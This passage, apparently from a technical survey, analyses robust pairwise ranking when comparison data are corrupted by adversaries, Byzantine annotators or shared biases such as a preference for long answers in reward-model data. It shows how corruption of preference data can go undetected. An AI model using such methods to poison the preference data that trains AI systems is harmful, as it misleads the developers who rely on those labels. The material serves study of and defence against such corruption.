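The "only if" part concerns the worst case. If the adversary controls half the edges across a cut, it can label them as if every item on one side were three times as strong. The true weights then fit one half of the crossing edges, and the false weights fit the other half equally well. Uncoordinated errors would do less damage. Suppose an item is compared with five others and three of those edges have unrelated errors. The two clean edges still imply the same weight for the item, while the other three each imply a different one, so an analyst would probably guess the right weight even though the majority condition fails.

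The theorem explains why one corrupted pair was enough to make the three-item example unidentifiable. Every cut of three items separates one item from the other two, so only two edges cross it, and a single corrupted edge produces a tie. With four items and every pair compared, at least three edges cross each cut, so the weights can still be identified if any one pair is corrupted.

### A corruption that leaves no trace

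Agarwal and colleagues give an example with five items and seven compared pairs. The adversary wants to promote items 1 and 2, so it changes only the three edges that join them to the other items.

| Item | True weight (out of 70) | Weight implied by the corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 14 | 28 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 |
| 5 | 21 | 12 |

The adversary multiplies the odds on each of the three edges by 3.5. Item 1's probability of beating each of items 3 and 4 rises from 1/3 to 7/11, and item 2's probability of beating item 4 rises from 1/2 to 7/9. The ratios within each group stay the same. All seven labels now fit the weights in the last column exactly, so no consistency check can detect the corruption. Item 1 moves from last place to second, and item 5 drops from first to third. A bias that all annotators shared in favour of items 1 and 2 could produce the same data.

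If the adversary changed only two of the three edges, the labels would still be inconsistent, but the wrong edge would appear corrupted. For example, if the adversary altered item 1's edges to items 3 and 4, the false weights would match six of the seven labels and the true weights only five, so the uncorrupted edge between items 2 and 4 would look like the error.

### The threshold of one quarter

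One way to limit the adversary is to cap the share of corrupted edges at each item, but whether this is enough depends on the graph. Suppose 1,000 items form two groups of 500, with every pair inside a group compared and each item compared with just one item in the other group. Only 500 of the 250,000 edges join the groups. Corrupting half of these breaks the majority condition, even though each item has at most one corrupted edge out of 500. Agarwal and colleagues found that two real datasets, one of GIFs and one of YouTube videos, contained cuts where a single corrupted edge could break this condition.

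Random comparison graphs tolerate much more corruption because they have no such bottlenecks. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, each pair is compared with the same probability, independently of the others. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if such a graph is large and not too sparse, the weights are identifiable when the adversary corrupts less than a quarter of each item's edges. Above a quarter, the adversary can choose corruptions that prevent any method from recovering the weights.

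The one-quarter threshold comes from cuts that divide the items into equal halves. About half of each item's edges cross such a cut, and the adversary must corrupt half of those, which is a quarter of the item's edges. For 1,000 items with about 100 edges each, roughly 25,000 of the graph's 50,000 edges cross the cut, and the adversary must corrupt about 12,500. Less balanced cuts require the adversary to corrupt a larger share of the edges of items on the smaller side. When that side is a single item, all its edges cross the cut, so the adversary must corrupt half of them.

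The theorem also gives a quick way to check a proposed set of weights. If the corruption is below the threshold, only the true weights match more than three quarters of the edges at every item. A simple majority at each item is not enough, since false weights can match nearly three quarters. This check doesn't find the weights, and testing every cut is impractical because even 20 items have 524,287 cuts.

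### Cycle inconsistency as evidence of corruption

The multiplication rule for odds extends to any closed loop of comparisons, where the odds must multiply to one. If they do not, and sampling noise is not the cause, at least one edge in the loop must be corrupted. Suppose we add a fourth item, D, to the running example, with weight 8 and honest comparisons with A, B and C. The 45 altered records lower A's odds over B from 2 to 55/95, or about 0.58.

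| Loop | Odds around the loop | Product |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.58 × 2 × 1/4 | 0.29 |
| A, B, D | 0.58 × 1/4 × 2 | 0.29 |
| A, C, D | 4 × 1/8 × 2 | 1 |
| B, C, D | 2 × 1/8 × 4 | 1 |

Only the pair A–B appears in both failing loops, and fitting the other five pairs gives the true weights. The discrepancy is large enough to notice in a modest sample. With 150 comparisons per pair, the logarithm of the first product is about four standard errors from zero. Checking the loops therefore identifies the pair that contains the false records, none of which R³M could find.

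*Robust Group Synchronization via Cycle-Edge Message Passing* (Lerman and Shi, 2019) develops this idea for problems such as estimating camera orientations from their relative rotations. Lerman and Shi prove that if all but one of the edges in a loop are clean, the loop's inconsistency equals the error in the remaining edge. In the table, the logarithm of 0.29 is −1.24, which equals the error in A's log-odds over B.

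Since nobody knows in advance which edges are clean, their algorithm starts by giving each edge the average inconsistency of its loops. It then recalculates these averages, giving less weight to loops whose other edges look corrupted. In the example, A–B starts at 1.24 and the uncorrupted pair A–C at 0.62. With a moderate setting for the weights, one round of recalculation leaves A–B at 1.24 and lowers A–C to 0.10. Their proofs require a bounded distance, and distances between log-odds are unbounded, so the proofs don't cover this example, which applies the algorithm only by analogy.

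A loop that passes the test may still contain corrupted edges. *Robust Statistical Ranking* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2014) shows what a loop-based method can miss. It models each comparison as a difference in score plus noise and, occasionally, a large outlier, and puts an L1 penalty on the outliers, as R³M does. It splits the data into a part that some set of scores explains perfectly and a cyclic part that no scores can explain, and finds outliers using the cyclic part alone. In the five-item example, the adversary adds log 3.5 to the log-odds of every edge across the cut, which has the same effect as adding log 3.5 to the scores of items 1 and 2. The corruption therefore has no cyclic part, and the method would find no outliers.

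Scattered errors are much easier to detect. Xu, Xiong and colleagues simulated 1,000 comparisons among 16 items and reversed some of them at random. With 30% reversed, their method rated a reversed comparison as more suspicious than a correct one 98% of the time. This fell to 90% with 40% reversed, and to 50%, the same as guessing, with half reversed. However, the correct comparisons always favored the better item. In Bradley–Terry data, the worse item sometimes wins by chance, and the method would presumably flag many of those results too.

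### Finding the corrupted pairs efficiently

Agarwal and colleagues turn the loop test into an algorithm for random graphs. The algorithm gives each edge a suspicion score between 0 and 1 by solving a linear program, which minimizes the sum of the scores subject to two kinds of linear constraint. The scores in every short inconsistent loop must add up to at least 1, because the loop contains at least one corrupted edge. The scores of the edges at each item must add up to less than a set share of the number of those edges, because the adversary can corrupt only a limited number of them.

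The algorithm then deletes every edge whose score is at least log d/(5 log n), where n is the number of items and d is the average number of edges per item. The loops in the program have at most 4 + log n/log d edges. If every edge in an inconsistent loop scored below the cutoff, their total would be less than 1, but the program requires at least 1. The algorithm therefore deletes at least one edge from every short inconsistent loop. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, after the deletions, uncorrupted paths still connect the two ends of any seriously corrupted edge. If such an edge remained, it would form an inconsistent loop with one of these paths, so the algorithm must have deleted it. The algorithm also deletes some uncorrupted edges, but no more than about 4% of those at any item.

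An ordinary ranking method then fits the remaining edges. When the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest is bounded, the total error in the weights, which sum to one, is at most of order √(log n/L), the same rate as without corruption. The error falls to zero as L grows, even if the adversary controls a fixed share of the edges.

The guarantee requires the share of corrupted edges at each item to be at most

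log d/(125 log n).

Dense graphs tolerate more corruption because they have shorter loops, so fewer edges could be responsible for each inconsistency. If the degree d is only of order log n, where n is the number of items, the share of corrupted edges that can be tolerated shrinks towards zero as n grows. If d grows as a fixed power of n, that share stays constant.

These rates are small in practice. With 1,000 items and 100 edges per item, the formula allows 0.53% corruption, or about half an edge per item, so no edges can be corrupted. If every pair is compared, it allows 0.8%, or about 8 edges per item, while the threshold of identifiability is about 250. The algorithm tolerated considerably more corruption in the experiments, so the constant 125 probably comes more from the proof than from a limit of the algorithm. However, the bound on the running time grows with the sixth power of d,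 so doubling the number of edges per item multiplies it by 64.

It is still unclear whether an efficient algorithm can get close to one quarter in sparse graphs. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a weaker adversary might allow higher rates. *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (2026) studies one such adversary and points out that merely adding edges to a comparison graph can make common ranking methods less accurate.

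*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) arranges the log-odds of all pairs in a table with one row and one column per item. Under Bradley–Terry, each entry is a difference of two scores, so the clean table has rank 2, meaning that every row is a combination of the same two rows. The paper then uses an existing method, robust principal component analysis, to split the observed table into a rank-2 part and a sparse part that contains the corruption.

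Nguyen and colleagues say that the number of corrupted pairs per item can grow in proportion to n. Their result for Bradley–Terry data limits this number to n/(1024μ²), where μ measures how unevenly the information is spread across the items. The paper's own formula makes μ² at least n/2, which puts the limit below one pair per item. A direct calculation for evenly spaced scores gives μ² of about 2, so the claim can hold in that case, but allowing even one corrupted pair per item still takes about 2,000 items. A few items with extreme scores would lower the limit further.

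### Few pairs or scattered records

How easy it is to detect a given number of false records depends on where they fall. In the running example, 150 comparisons per pair are enough to detect 45 false records on A–B, but not a random flip rate of 0.1, which produces about 45 false records spread over all three pairs. The scattered flips do less harm, though, because they leave the order intact.

To see how the two sparse models treat this difference in a larger example, suppose an analyst compares each pair among 100 items 100 times, which gives 495,000 records.

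| Corruption | Share of records | Share of pairs affected | Exact recovery as comparisons per pair grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records on 49 pairs, no two sharing an item | 1% | 1% | Yes, by the cut theorem |
| 1% of records, scattered at random | 1% | 63% | Neither theorem guarantees it |
| 4,950 false records in total, however many honest ones arrive | Falls to zero | Up to 100% | Yes, by the R³M theorem |

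The R³M theorem depends only on the number of false records, so it gives the same bound for the first two rows. The cut theorem depends only on which pairs contain false records, so one false record in a pair counts as much as a hundred. It is therefore too pessimistic about the second row, where a typical pair has one false record in 100. That record moves the pair's win rate by one percentage point, well within the sampling error of about four points. The weights will be slightly wrong, but the order of clearly separated items should still be correct.

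The pair model suits a leaderboard, where each model meets many others and a seller's campaign or a software fault may affect particular match-ups. It is less suited to most reward-model data. If each prompt has only two responses and one comparison, the graph consists of isolated edges, with no loops. The only redundancy then comes from fitting many prompts with the same reward-model parameters. This can make a false record detectable if it contradicts a pattern in the other records, but the reward model could learn a systematic error as part of the pattern.

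The pair model also works poorly when several annotators judge each pair. If 5% of annotators are bad and ten judge each pair, about 40% of the pairs contain at least one bad answer, which is above the threshold of one quarter. Datar and colleagues calculate that, if every such pair counts as corrupted, Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee allows a share of bad annotators that shrinks to zero as the number of items grows. Their own method uses the record of who gave each answer and can potentially tolerate any share of bad annotators below one half.

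## What changes when whole annotators are corrupted?

A dishonest annotator can give bad answers on every pair, but all those answers carry the same annotator ID. An analyst who has the IDs can therefore compare each annotator with the rest.

### Bad answers with a common label

In the model of Datar and colleagues, F of the K annotators are Byzantine, meaning that their answers may be arbitrary and coordinated. The other K − F answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, all with the same weights. Before collecting answers, the analyst picks annotators at random for each pair. Under this model, an annotator who sees the same pair again repeats the first answer, so asking twice adds no information.

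In the running example, suppose the 450 records come from 150 annotators who each judge all three pairs once. Fifteen of these annotators are Byzantine and always choose the weaker item.

| Pair | 135 honest annotators | 15 Byzantine annotators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 90–45 | 0–15 | 90–60 |
| B against C | 90–45 | 0–15 | 90–60 |
| A against C | 108–27 | 0–15 | 108–42 |

The fitted weights are about 2.4 : 1.6 : 1, so the gaps shrink but the order stays the same. An adversary who could alter any 45 records would put B first by altering only comparisons between A and B. Fifteen corrupted annotators can't do that, because each judges that pair only once.

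The corruption is almost undetectable in the pair totals. The odds for A over C should be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and are 2.57, a difference of less than half a standard error. Grouping the answers by annotator ID gives much stronger evidence. An honest annotator chooses the weaker item in all three pairs with probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/45, so about 3 of 150 honest annotators would do so. Here about 18 do, roughly eight standard deviations more than expected. Deleting all 18 gives weights of about 4.5 : 2.1 : 1, which are slightly too spread out because three of the deleted annotators were honest, but are closer to the truth than the original fit.

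If the same 45 bad answers were scattered at random among the 150 annotators, the pair totals would not change. Only about 7 annotators would then have chosen the weaker item every time, which could easily happen by chance.

### Converting annotators into records

A share f of the annotators supplies a share f of the records only if everyone does the same amount of work. If each bad annotator submits r times as many answers as each honest one, the bad share of the records is

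fr / (1 − f + fr).

With f = 0.05, this is 34% when r = 10 and one half when r = 19. Paying by the answer may well produce such differences, since someone who doesn't read the responses can work faster. The analyst can cap each person's answers or give every annotator equal total weight, though either makes the estimates somewhat less precise. Neither helps against a person who opens many accounts, because each account counts as another annotator. Agarwal and colleagues list fake accounts among the ways sellers manipulate rankings.

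Converting in the other direction, from bad records to bad annotators, can greatly exaggerate the corruption. Suppose 10% of records are bad, scattered at random, and each annotator gives 20 answers. About 88% of annotators then have at least one bad record. If each of them counts as Byzantine, only about 12% of annotators are honest and no guarantee applies, even though 90% of the records are good.

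The share of bad answers also varies from pair to pair by chance. If 20% of a large crowd is Byzantine and five random annotators judge each pair, Byzantine annotators are the majority on about 6% of pairs. With 25 annotators per pair, this happens on fewer than one pair in 2,000.

### Why an ordinary ranking method fails

Datar and colleagues study an attack on Rank Centrality, a common ranking method based on a random walk between items. From item i, the walk moves to item j with probability proportional to j's share of wins over i. The walk therefore spends more time on strong items, and with clean data the long-run share of time at each item is proportional to its weight. If all annotators are honest, the error goes to zero as the numbers of items and comparisons per pair grow.

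In the attack, every Byzantine annotator votes against the true order, which doesn't require knowing the comparison graph or anyone else's votes. Datar and colleagues prove that if a constant share of annotators does this, there are weights for which the error does not go to zero. They measure error as the length of the error vector divided by the length of the true weight vector. With a largest weight four times the smallest and 20% of annotators Byzantine, their lower bound is only about 0.0003 when there are many items, but it doesn't shrink with more data.

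In practice the damage is much larger. If a fraction f of annotators vote against the true order, a pair in which the better item wins with probability p among the other annotators appears reversed once (1 − f)p falls below one half. In the example, the pairs A, B and B, C both appear reversed when f exceeds one quarter. At 30%, B appears to beat A and C appears to beat B, while A still beats C 56% of the time.

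### Filtering out suspicious annotators

Datar and colleagues filter out some annotators and then run Rank Centrality on the remaining answers. Their filter works on one item at a time. A random group of k annotators compares the item with all d of its neighbours in the comparison graph, and the filter checks for annotators whose answers are far from the group's median.

Suppose the item has 100 neighbours of equal strength. An honest annotator gives it about 50 wins, with a standard deviation of 5. A corrupted annotator who always votes against the item gives it no wins and is easy to spot. But a more careful one could vote for the item in its comparisons with the first 50 neighbours and against it in the other 50, giving it exactly 50 wins, which looks normal.

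To catch this, the filter gives each neighbour a plus or minus sign and subtracts the wins over "minus" neighbours from the wins over "plus" neighbours. If the first 50 neighbours are plus and the rest are minus, an honest annotator scores about 0, again with a standard deviation of 5, and the careful one scores 50. The filter tries every pattern of signs, so it will find the one that exposes a given attack.

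For each pattern, the filter computes the median score and flags annotators whose scores differ from it by more than a tolerance of order √(d log k). The median is a safe reference point when honest annotators are a majority by some margin. Nearly all of them score close to the expected value, so more than half of all scores are close to it, and the median is too. Extreme answers can, however, pull the mean far from the expected value.

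The filter removes flagged annotators only if their number exceeds about eight times the largest number of neighbours any item has. Honest annotators sometimes have unusual scores, but the proof shows that they make up at most a quarter of any flagged group this large. Smaller groups stay because they can't do enough damage to matter, and so do Byzantine annotators who answer almost normally. Datar and colleagues point out that removing these near-normal annotators would also throw away their useful answers.

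Checking every pattern takes too long when items have many neighbours, because an item with 100 neighbours has about 10³⁰ patterns. A faster version splits the neighbours into groups of about log₂ n, where n is the number of items, and checks each group separately. With 1,000 items and 100 neighbours, this leaves about 10,000 patterns to check per item.

The guarantee holds for any Byzantine share below one half, but the data requirement rises steeply near that limit. At a share of 20%, the number of answers per pair must be at least 50 times the largest number of neighbours. At 40%, it must be 450 times. The relative error is then at most a constant times

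max(d_max/k, √(log k / d_min)),

where d_max and d_min are the largest and smallest numbers of neighbours. The second term does not fall as more annotators judge each pair. An honest annotator's score over d questions varies by about √d, so a dishonest one can hide a shift of that size, or about 1/√d per question. Reducing it requires more questions per annotator.

The constant is 480 times the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, raised to the power 5/2, so the bound is uninformative for any realistic dataset. The tolerance in the proof is also too loose to use. Datar and colleagues calculate that the fast version would remove annotators only if there were more than about 10²¹ items, so they set tighter tolerances by hand in their experiments. The table shows their results for 200 items, 100 comparisons per pair and 30% Byzantine annotators. The rank correlation is 1 when the estimated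 order is exactly right and about 0 when it is random.

| What the Byzantine annotators do | Error, Rank Centrality | Error, with filter | Rank correlation, Rank Centrality | Rank correlation, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always vote against the true order | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| All follow one random order | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Answer honestly, then reverse the answer | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
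| Vote against the true order on about half the pairs | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The attack that most damages the unfiltered method is also the easiest to filter out, presumably because it makes the corrupted annotators so unusual. An attack in which they follow one random order works better against the filter. But these are only four simple strategies, and an adversary who knew the hand-set tolerances could probably do better.

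### Why nothing works once half the annotators are bad

To prove that no algorithm can work for all weights once F reaches K/2, Datar and colleagues consider two scenarios. In the first, annotators 1 to K/2 are honest and answer from the true weights, while the others are Byzantine and answer from a different set. In the second, each half answers as before, but the other set of weights is the true one, so the later half is honest and the earlier half is Byzantine.

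Every annotator behaves identically in both worlds, so the data, including annotator IDs, have the same distribution. Suppose an algorithm came close to the true weights with probability above one half in each world. The two probabilities would add up to more than 1, so the algorithm would sometimes have to give one answer close to both sets of weights, which is impossible if the sets are far apart. In the proof, half of the items are strong and half are weak, and the two sets swap these roles. If strong items have four times the weight of weak ones, no algorithm can guarantee a relative error below about 0.51 in both worlds. When F is larger than K/2, the extra Byzantine annotators can give the same useless answer to every question, which leaves an even split among the rest.

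This rules out a single reliable answer, but *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) discusses two alternatives for settings with a dishonest majority. The algorithm can return a short list of answers that includes a good one, or the analyst can obtain a small amount of data known to be clean. In the two worlds above, a few trusted comparisons between strong and weak items would be enough to tell which world is the real one.

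The threshold is half of the annotators when the adversary corrupts whole annotators, but one quarter of each item's edges when it corrupts whole pairs in a random graph. In both models, recovery fails once half of the evidence linking two groups of items is bad. A quarter is enough for an adversary who picks pairs because it can corrupt only those that join two equal halves of the items. Byzantine annotators receive their pairs at random, so they supply about the same share of the answers everywhere and must be half of all annotators to supply half the evidence between any two groups.

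This protection weakens if annotators can choose their own pairs. With 100 items, a random pair includes a particular item 2% of the time. A coalition of 2% of the annotators could supply half of the answers about that item by judging only pairs that include it. Limiting how often one annotator can judge the same item would prevent this.

### Annotators who follow the reversed model

*Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (Suh, Tan and Zhao, 2016) studies a much weaker adversary. Its bad annotators choose item i over item j with probability w_j/(w_i + w_j), the reverse of the honest model. If a share f of annotators is bad, each pair has the same observed probability p′ as under random flips at rate f, so the correction for flips recovers the clean probability p when f is known. This explains why reversed answers did so little harm to the order in the table above.

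Suh and colleagues want to identify the best items, not to estimate every weight. Let Δ be the difference in weight between the last item on the list and the first one left off it, divided by the largest weight. When f is known, the number of comparisons needed is of order

n log n / [(1 − 2f)² Δ²].

Provably, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Annotators who answer by coin toss do less harm than those who reverse their answers, because (1 − 2f)² becomes (1 − f)². At f = 0.4, reversed answers multiply the amount of data needed by 25, while coin tosses multiply it by 2.8.

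When f is unknown, Suh and colleagues first estimate it and then apply the correction. Their bound on the number of comparisons needed rises to order n log² n / [(1 − 2f)⁴ Δ⁴], so at f = 0.4 the factor that depends on f grows from 25 to 625. It is an open question whether a better method could avoid this increase.

The estimate uses the covariance between outcomes on different pairs, so it works only if the analyst knows which answers came from the same annotator. If an annotator judges two pairs with clean probabilities p and q, the covariance between the two outcomes is f(1 − f)(2p − 1)(2q − 1). If individual records are flipped independently instead, the covariance is zero. For A against B and B against C with f = 0.1, an annotator prefers the stronger item both times with probability 0.411, compared with 0.401 under independent flips. With about 2,200 annotators, this difference would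 equal two standard errors. Without annotator IDs, detecting flips at the same rate with the multiplication rule for odds takes about 25,000 comparisons of each pair.

The covariance also reveals f. Dividing it by the product of the observed leads, (2p′ − 1)(2q′ − 1), gives

f(1 − f) / (1 − 2f)²,

which does not depend on p or q. In the example this is 0.01/0.071 = 0.14, so f is 0.1 or 0.9. Assuming that most annotators are honest leaves only 0.1. The calculation doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model for the honest answers, but it does require one annotator's honest answers to be independent of each other.

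Exact reversal is a strong assumption, and several later methods relax it by estimating a separate reliability for each annotator. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) model the probability that annotator k prefers behaviour sequence i to sequence j as σ(α_k(R_i − R_j)), where R_i and R_j are the sequences' rewards and α_k is the trust in the annotator. A positive α_k means the annotator is useful, and a value near zero means their answers are noise. A negative value means the model should reverse their answers, and an exactly reversed annotator has α_k = −1.

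Changing the sign of every reward and every α_k leaves all the predictions the same, so the data cannot show whether the majority is honest or reversed. This is the same ambiguity as in the two worlds. Hosseini and colleagues assume that the majority is reliable, and their method chose the correct sign about 99% of the time in simulations where this was true.

Modelling annotators separately can improve the estimated ranking considerably. In one simulation with a third of users adversarial, *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) reports a rank correlation of 0.38 for plain Bradley–Terry and 0.82 for two models that give each annotator a parameter. However, a single parameter can only describe consistent behaviour, so it cannot capture a Byzantine annotator who answers honestly on most pairs to gain trust and lies about one item.

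### What grouping by source can gain

Qiao and Valiant ask how much it helps to know which data came from the same source. In their model, each source supplies a batch of k independent draws. A share ε of the sources is bad and may choose its data after seeing everyone else's. The honest sources draw from distributions within total variation distance η of a common target. The best achievable error is of order

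η + ε/√k,

even with unlimited sources. Without batches, the contamination term would be of order ε.

Batches help because the adversary has to make each whole batch look plausible. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the task is to estimate how often A beats B. If each source gives one answer, the adversary can make two win rates up to 11 percentage points apart produce the same data. If each source gives 100 independent answers, the analyst sees how many wins each source reports. When the true win rate is near 50%, honest counts have a standard deviation of about 5, so a small change in the win rate noticeably shifts their distribution, and the adversary can hide a difference of only about 1.4 points.

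Their algorithm applies this idea to each possible set of outcomes, counting how many draws in each batch fall in the set. It then looks for a probability whose predicted counts match the observed distribution across batches, apart from a small share. Finally, it finds a distribution consistent with all these estimates. The running time grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, and the proof requires ε below 1/900.

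Later work made the computation more practical. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) gives an algorithm with a contamination error of order ε^(1−1/t)√(t/k), for any integer t ≥ 4. Its running time is polynomial in the number of possible outcomes when t and k are fixed. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) presents the model as a description of crowdsourcing, in which honest users provide small batches and differ slightly from one another.

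Applying this to comparisons is awkward because people don't give independent answers when they see the same pair a hundred times, so a batch would have to contain different pairs. If each annotator judges pairs drawn at random, one can treat every combination of a pair and a winner as a possible outcome, and the theorem then applies. But it requires a number of annotators of order (s + k)/ε², where s is the number of possible outcomes. Ten items have 90 possible outcomes, so with ε = 0.001 and 20 answers each, the theorem requires over 100 million annotators before any constant factor. The number is this large mostly because this approach ignores the Bradley–Terry model, which describes all 90 probabilities with nine score differences.

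The closest result for preferences concerns full rankings. Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, assume that every honest voter ranks all n items according to a Mallows model, in which a ranking's probability shrinks by a factor φ for each pair it orders differently from a central ranking. Up to 10% of the voters may submit any ranking after seeing the others.

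Liu and Moitra measure error by squaring the number of places each item moves, adding the squares and taking the square root. Given enough voters, their efficient algorithm has an error of at most order

ε log(1/ε) / (1 − φ),

which does not depend on the number of items. With ε = 0.05 and φ = 0.99, this is about 15 before the constant factor, equivalent to 225 items that are each one place off. That would be a small error in a list of several thousand items. The number of voters must grow roughly as (n/ε)², though, and few projects could ask anyone to rank thousands of items.

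Liu and Moitra leave efficient robust algorithms for other ranking models as an open question. Datar and colleagues cover Bradley–Terry comparisons, but their error bound, unlike ε/√k, does not shrink when fewer annotators are corrupted. No one seems to have proved the full gain from batches for pairwise comparisons.

Recent theory for reward models often leaves out annotators. Ni and Lai count individual flips, and *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that an attacker corrupts a share of the dataset. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) models people who misreport their preferences to pull the trained model towards their own goals. It looks for rules that remove the incentive to lie, which is a different problem from tolerating arbitrary answers.

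### Honest annotators who disagree

The guarantees for Byzantine annotators, reversed annotators and corrupted rankings all assume that honest annotators share one unbiased model. Datar et al. and Suh et al. give them identical weights, and Liu and Moitra give them the same central ranking. Qiao and Valiant allow honest sources to differ by up to η, but the error can then be at least η however large the batches are, because all the honest sources might deviate in the same direction.

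Real annotators may disagree for good reasons. Suppose 120 of the 150 annotators have weights 4 : 2 : 1, while the other 30 sincerely prefer C and have weights 1 : 2 : 4. These 30 behave exactly like the reversed annotators of Suh and colleagues. With enough answers per person, a filter could remove them, and a method with signed trust would count their preferences backwards. Both would recover the majority's weights, which may not be what the analyst wants. Because these methods judge each annotator against the majority, an error that most annotators share would shift the standard.

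## Can any of these models describe a bias that all annotators share?

Suppose all the annotators are honest and careful, but they all like long answers slightly more than they should. This is a shared systematic bias, a distortion that pushes the answers of all or most annotators the same way. Models that limit how far the data can be from the truth can include such a bias if it is weak, but their guarantees only bound the error it causes. Theorems that guarantee exact recovery exclude it by assumption. A shared bias is difficult to handle because it can produce data that fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but with the wrong scores.

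### A bias that adds to the score

Let b_i be the amount by which annotators overrate item i, on the same scale as the scores. Item i then beats item j with probability

σ(θ_i − θ_j + b_i − b_j).

Length is an obvious candidate for b. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to choose the longer response across several ways of collecting preferences. It also cites evidence that they reward sycophantic responses, which tell users what they want to hear. Suppose every 100 extra words double a response's odds of winning. In the running example, suppose A and B are the same length and C is 300 words longer. The bias then multiplies C's weight by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the true weights 4 : 2 : 1 appear as 4 : 2 : 8.

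| Pair | True probability that the first item wins | Observed probability | True odds | Observed odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 2 |
| B against C | 2/3 | 1/5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| A against C | 4/5 | 1/3 | 4 | 0.5 |

C should come last but now comes first. The odds still multiply as the Bradley–Terry model requires (2 × 0.25 = 0.5), so an ordinary fit to unlimited data returns 4 : 2 : 8 exactly.

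With a shared bias b, the probability that i beats j is σ((θ_i + b_i) − (θ_j + b_j)). This is the Bradley–Terry model with scores θ + b, so only the sum of score and bias affects the outcomes. For any other scores θ′, the bias b′ = θ + b − θ′ gives exactly the same probabilities. The weights 4 : 2 : 8 could come from true weights 4 : 2 : 1 and an eightfold bias towards C, from three equally good items whose biases multiply their weights by 4, 2 and 8, or from unbiased annotators who rightly think C is best. The true scores and their order are therefore not identifiable.

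If the bias depends only on length, A's true weight must be twice B's, because A and B are equally long. C's true weight could still be anything, because how much annotators overvalue each extra word can't be determined from the comparisons. Annotators may also be partly right to prefer longer answers, which can contain more useful information. Two analysts with the same data could therefore disagree about whether C's lead is a bias at all, and more comparisons from the same annotators wouldn't settle it.

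### Biased data that look exactly like clean data

The weights 4 : 2 : 8 are proportional to 2 : 1 : 4, which are the original example's weights with the names exchanged. C has taken A's place, A has taken B's, and B has taken C's. Any method that ignores the items' names must therefore treat the biased data exactly as it would treat clean data.

This makes the behaviour of the robust methods easy to predict. R³M, the method of Bukharin and colleagues that gives a separate shift to each surprising record, turned clean weights of 4 : 2 : 1 into 7.8 : 2.8 : 1 with a penalty of 0.5. On the biased data it gives C, A and B the same 7.8 : 2.8 : 1, so C's false lead over A grows from a ratio of 2 to 2.8. Trimming the least probable tenth of the records raises the ratio to about 3.2. Both methods discount upsets, which here include the wins of A and B over C, the outcomes that the true scores make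 more likely.

A formal test of the model has the same problem. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) defines a distance between a set of pairwise probabilities and the nearest Bradley–Terry model, and tests whether that distance is zero. The paper proves that, up to a constant factor, no test can detect smaller departures than this one can. The probabilities behind the biased data have a distance of zero, so the test is no more likely to reject the biased data than the clean data.

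Accuracy on new comparisons is misleading if they come from the same annotators. The false order C, A, B predicts 71% of new records correctly, while the true order A, B, C predicts only 40%. A developer who used this accuracy to choose between two reward models would keep the biased one.

High test accuracy is weak evidence that a learned reward is correct, even when the labels contain no shared bias. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used labels generated from a known reward for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. A reward model trained on about 52,000 comparisons agreed with 97% of the test labels, but an arm trained on this learned reward succeeded in only 10% of trials, compared with 83% for one trained on the true reward. The reward model had picked up features that were correlated with success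 in the training data but did not cause it. A shared bias would add another source of error, and test accuracy would not reveal it because the test labels would contain the same bias.

### Why searching for inconsistency finds nothing

Many methods look for corruption in the part of the data that no set of scores can explain. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) developed the mathematics behind this approach, which later authors call HodgeRank. The paper treats preferences as a flow along the edges of the comparison graph. For Bradley–Terry data, the flow from one item to another is the log-odds between them.

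Every such flow is the sum of a gradient part, which consists of differences between scores, and the cyclic part, which no scores can produce. Jiang and colleagues divide the cyclic part into inconsistencies around triangles and those that appear only around longer loops. The gradient and cyclic parts are orthogonal, so adding score differences to the data leaves the cyclic part unchanged.

In the running example, the bias leaves the log-odds of A over B unchanged, lowers those of B over C by 2.08 and raises those of C over A by 2.08. These changes add up to zero around the loop, so the bias is a gradient flow with no cyclic part. It has the same effect as adding 2.08 to C's score. With ten items and every pair compared, an additive bias would pass all 36 consistency checks.

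Xu and colleagues, whose *Robust Statistical Ranking* uses this decomposition to find outliers, make the consequence easy to see in symbols. Let Y be the list of comparisons, X the matrix that turns scores into differences, and γ the list of outliers. Their method chooses γ to minimize

½‖UᵀY − Uᵀγ‖² + λ‖γ‖₁,

where Uᵀ is a matrix that keeps only the cyclic part of the data. Under a shared bias, Y = X(θ + b) + noise. Since UᵀX = 0, the method searches for outliers in Uᵀ(noise), and the bias has vanished before the search begins. A second step fits scores to the data after subtracting the outliers, and it returns θ + b plus sampling error.

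Jiang and colleagues call the size of the cyclic part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They expect a ranking with a small cyclic part to reflect a majority consensus. That is correct in the example, because most annotators prefer C. But the certificate measures whether a single set of scores can summarize the preferences, not whether the preferences are right.

### Testing each model on the example

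Even if we cannot detect the bias from the data, a contamination model might still allow for it. The table shows what each model would need to turn the clean probabilities for weights 4 : 2 : 1 into the observed ones when the three pairs are equally common. It also includes a much weaker bias, which multiplies C's weight by 1.2.

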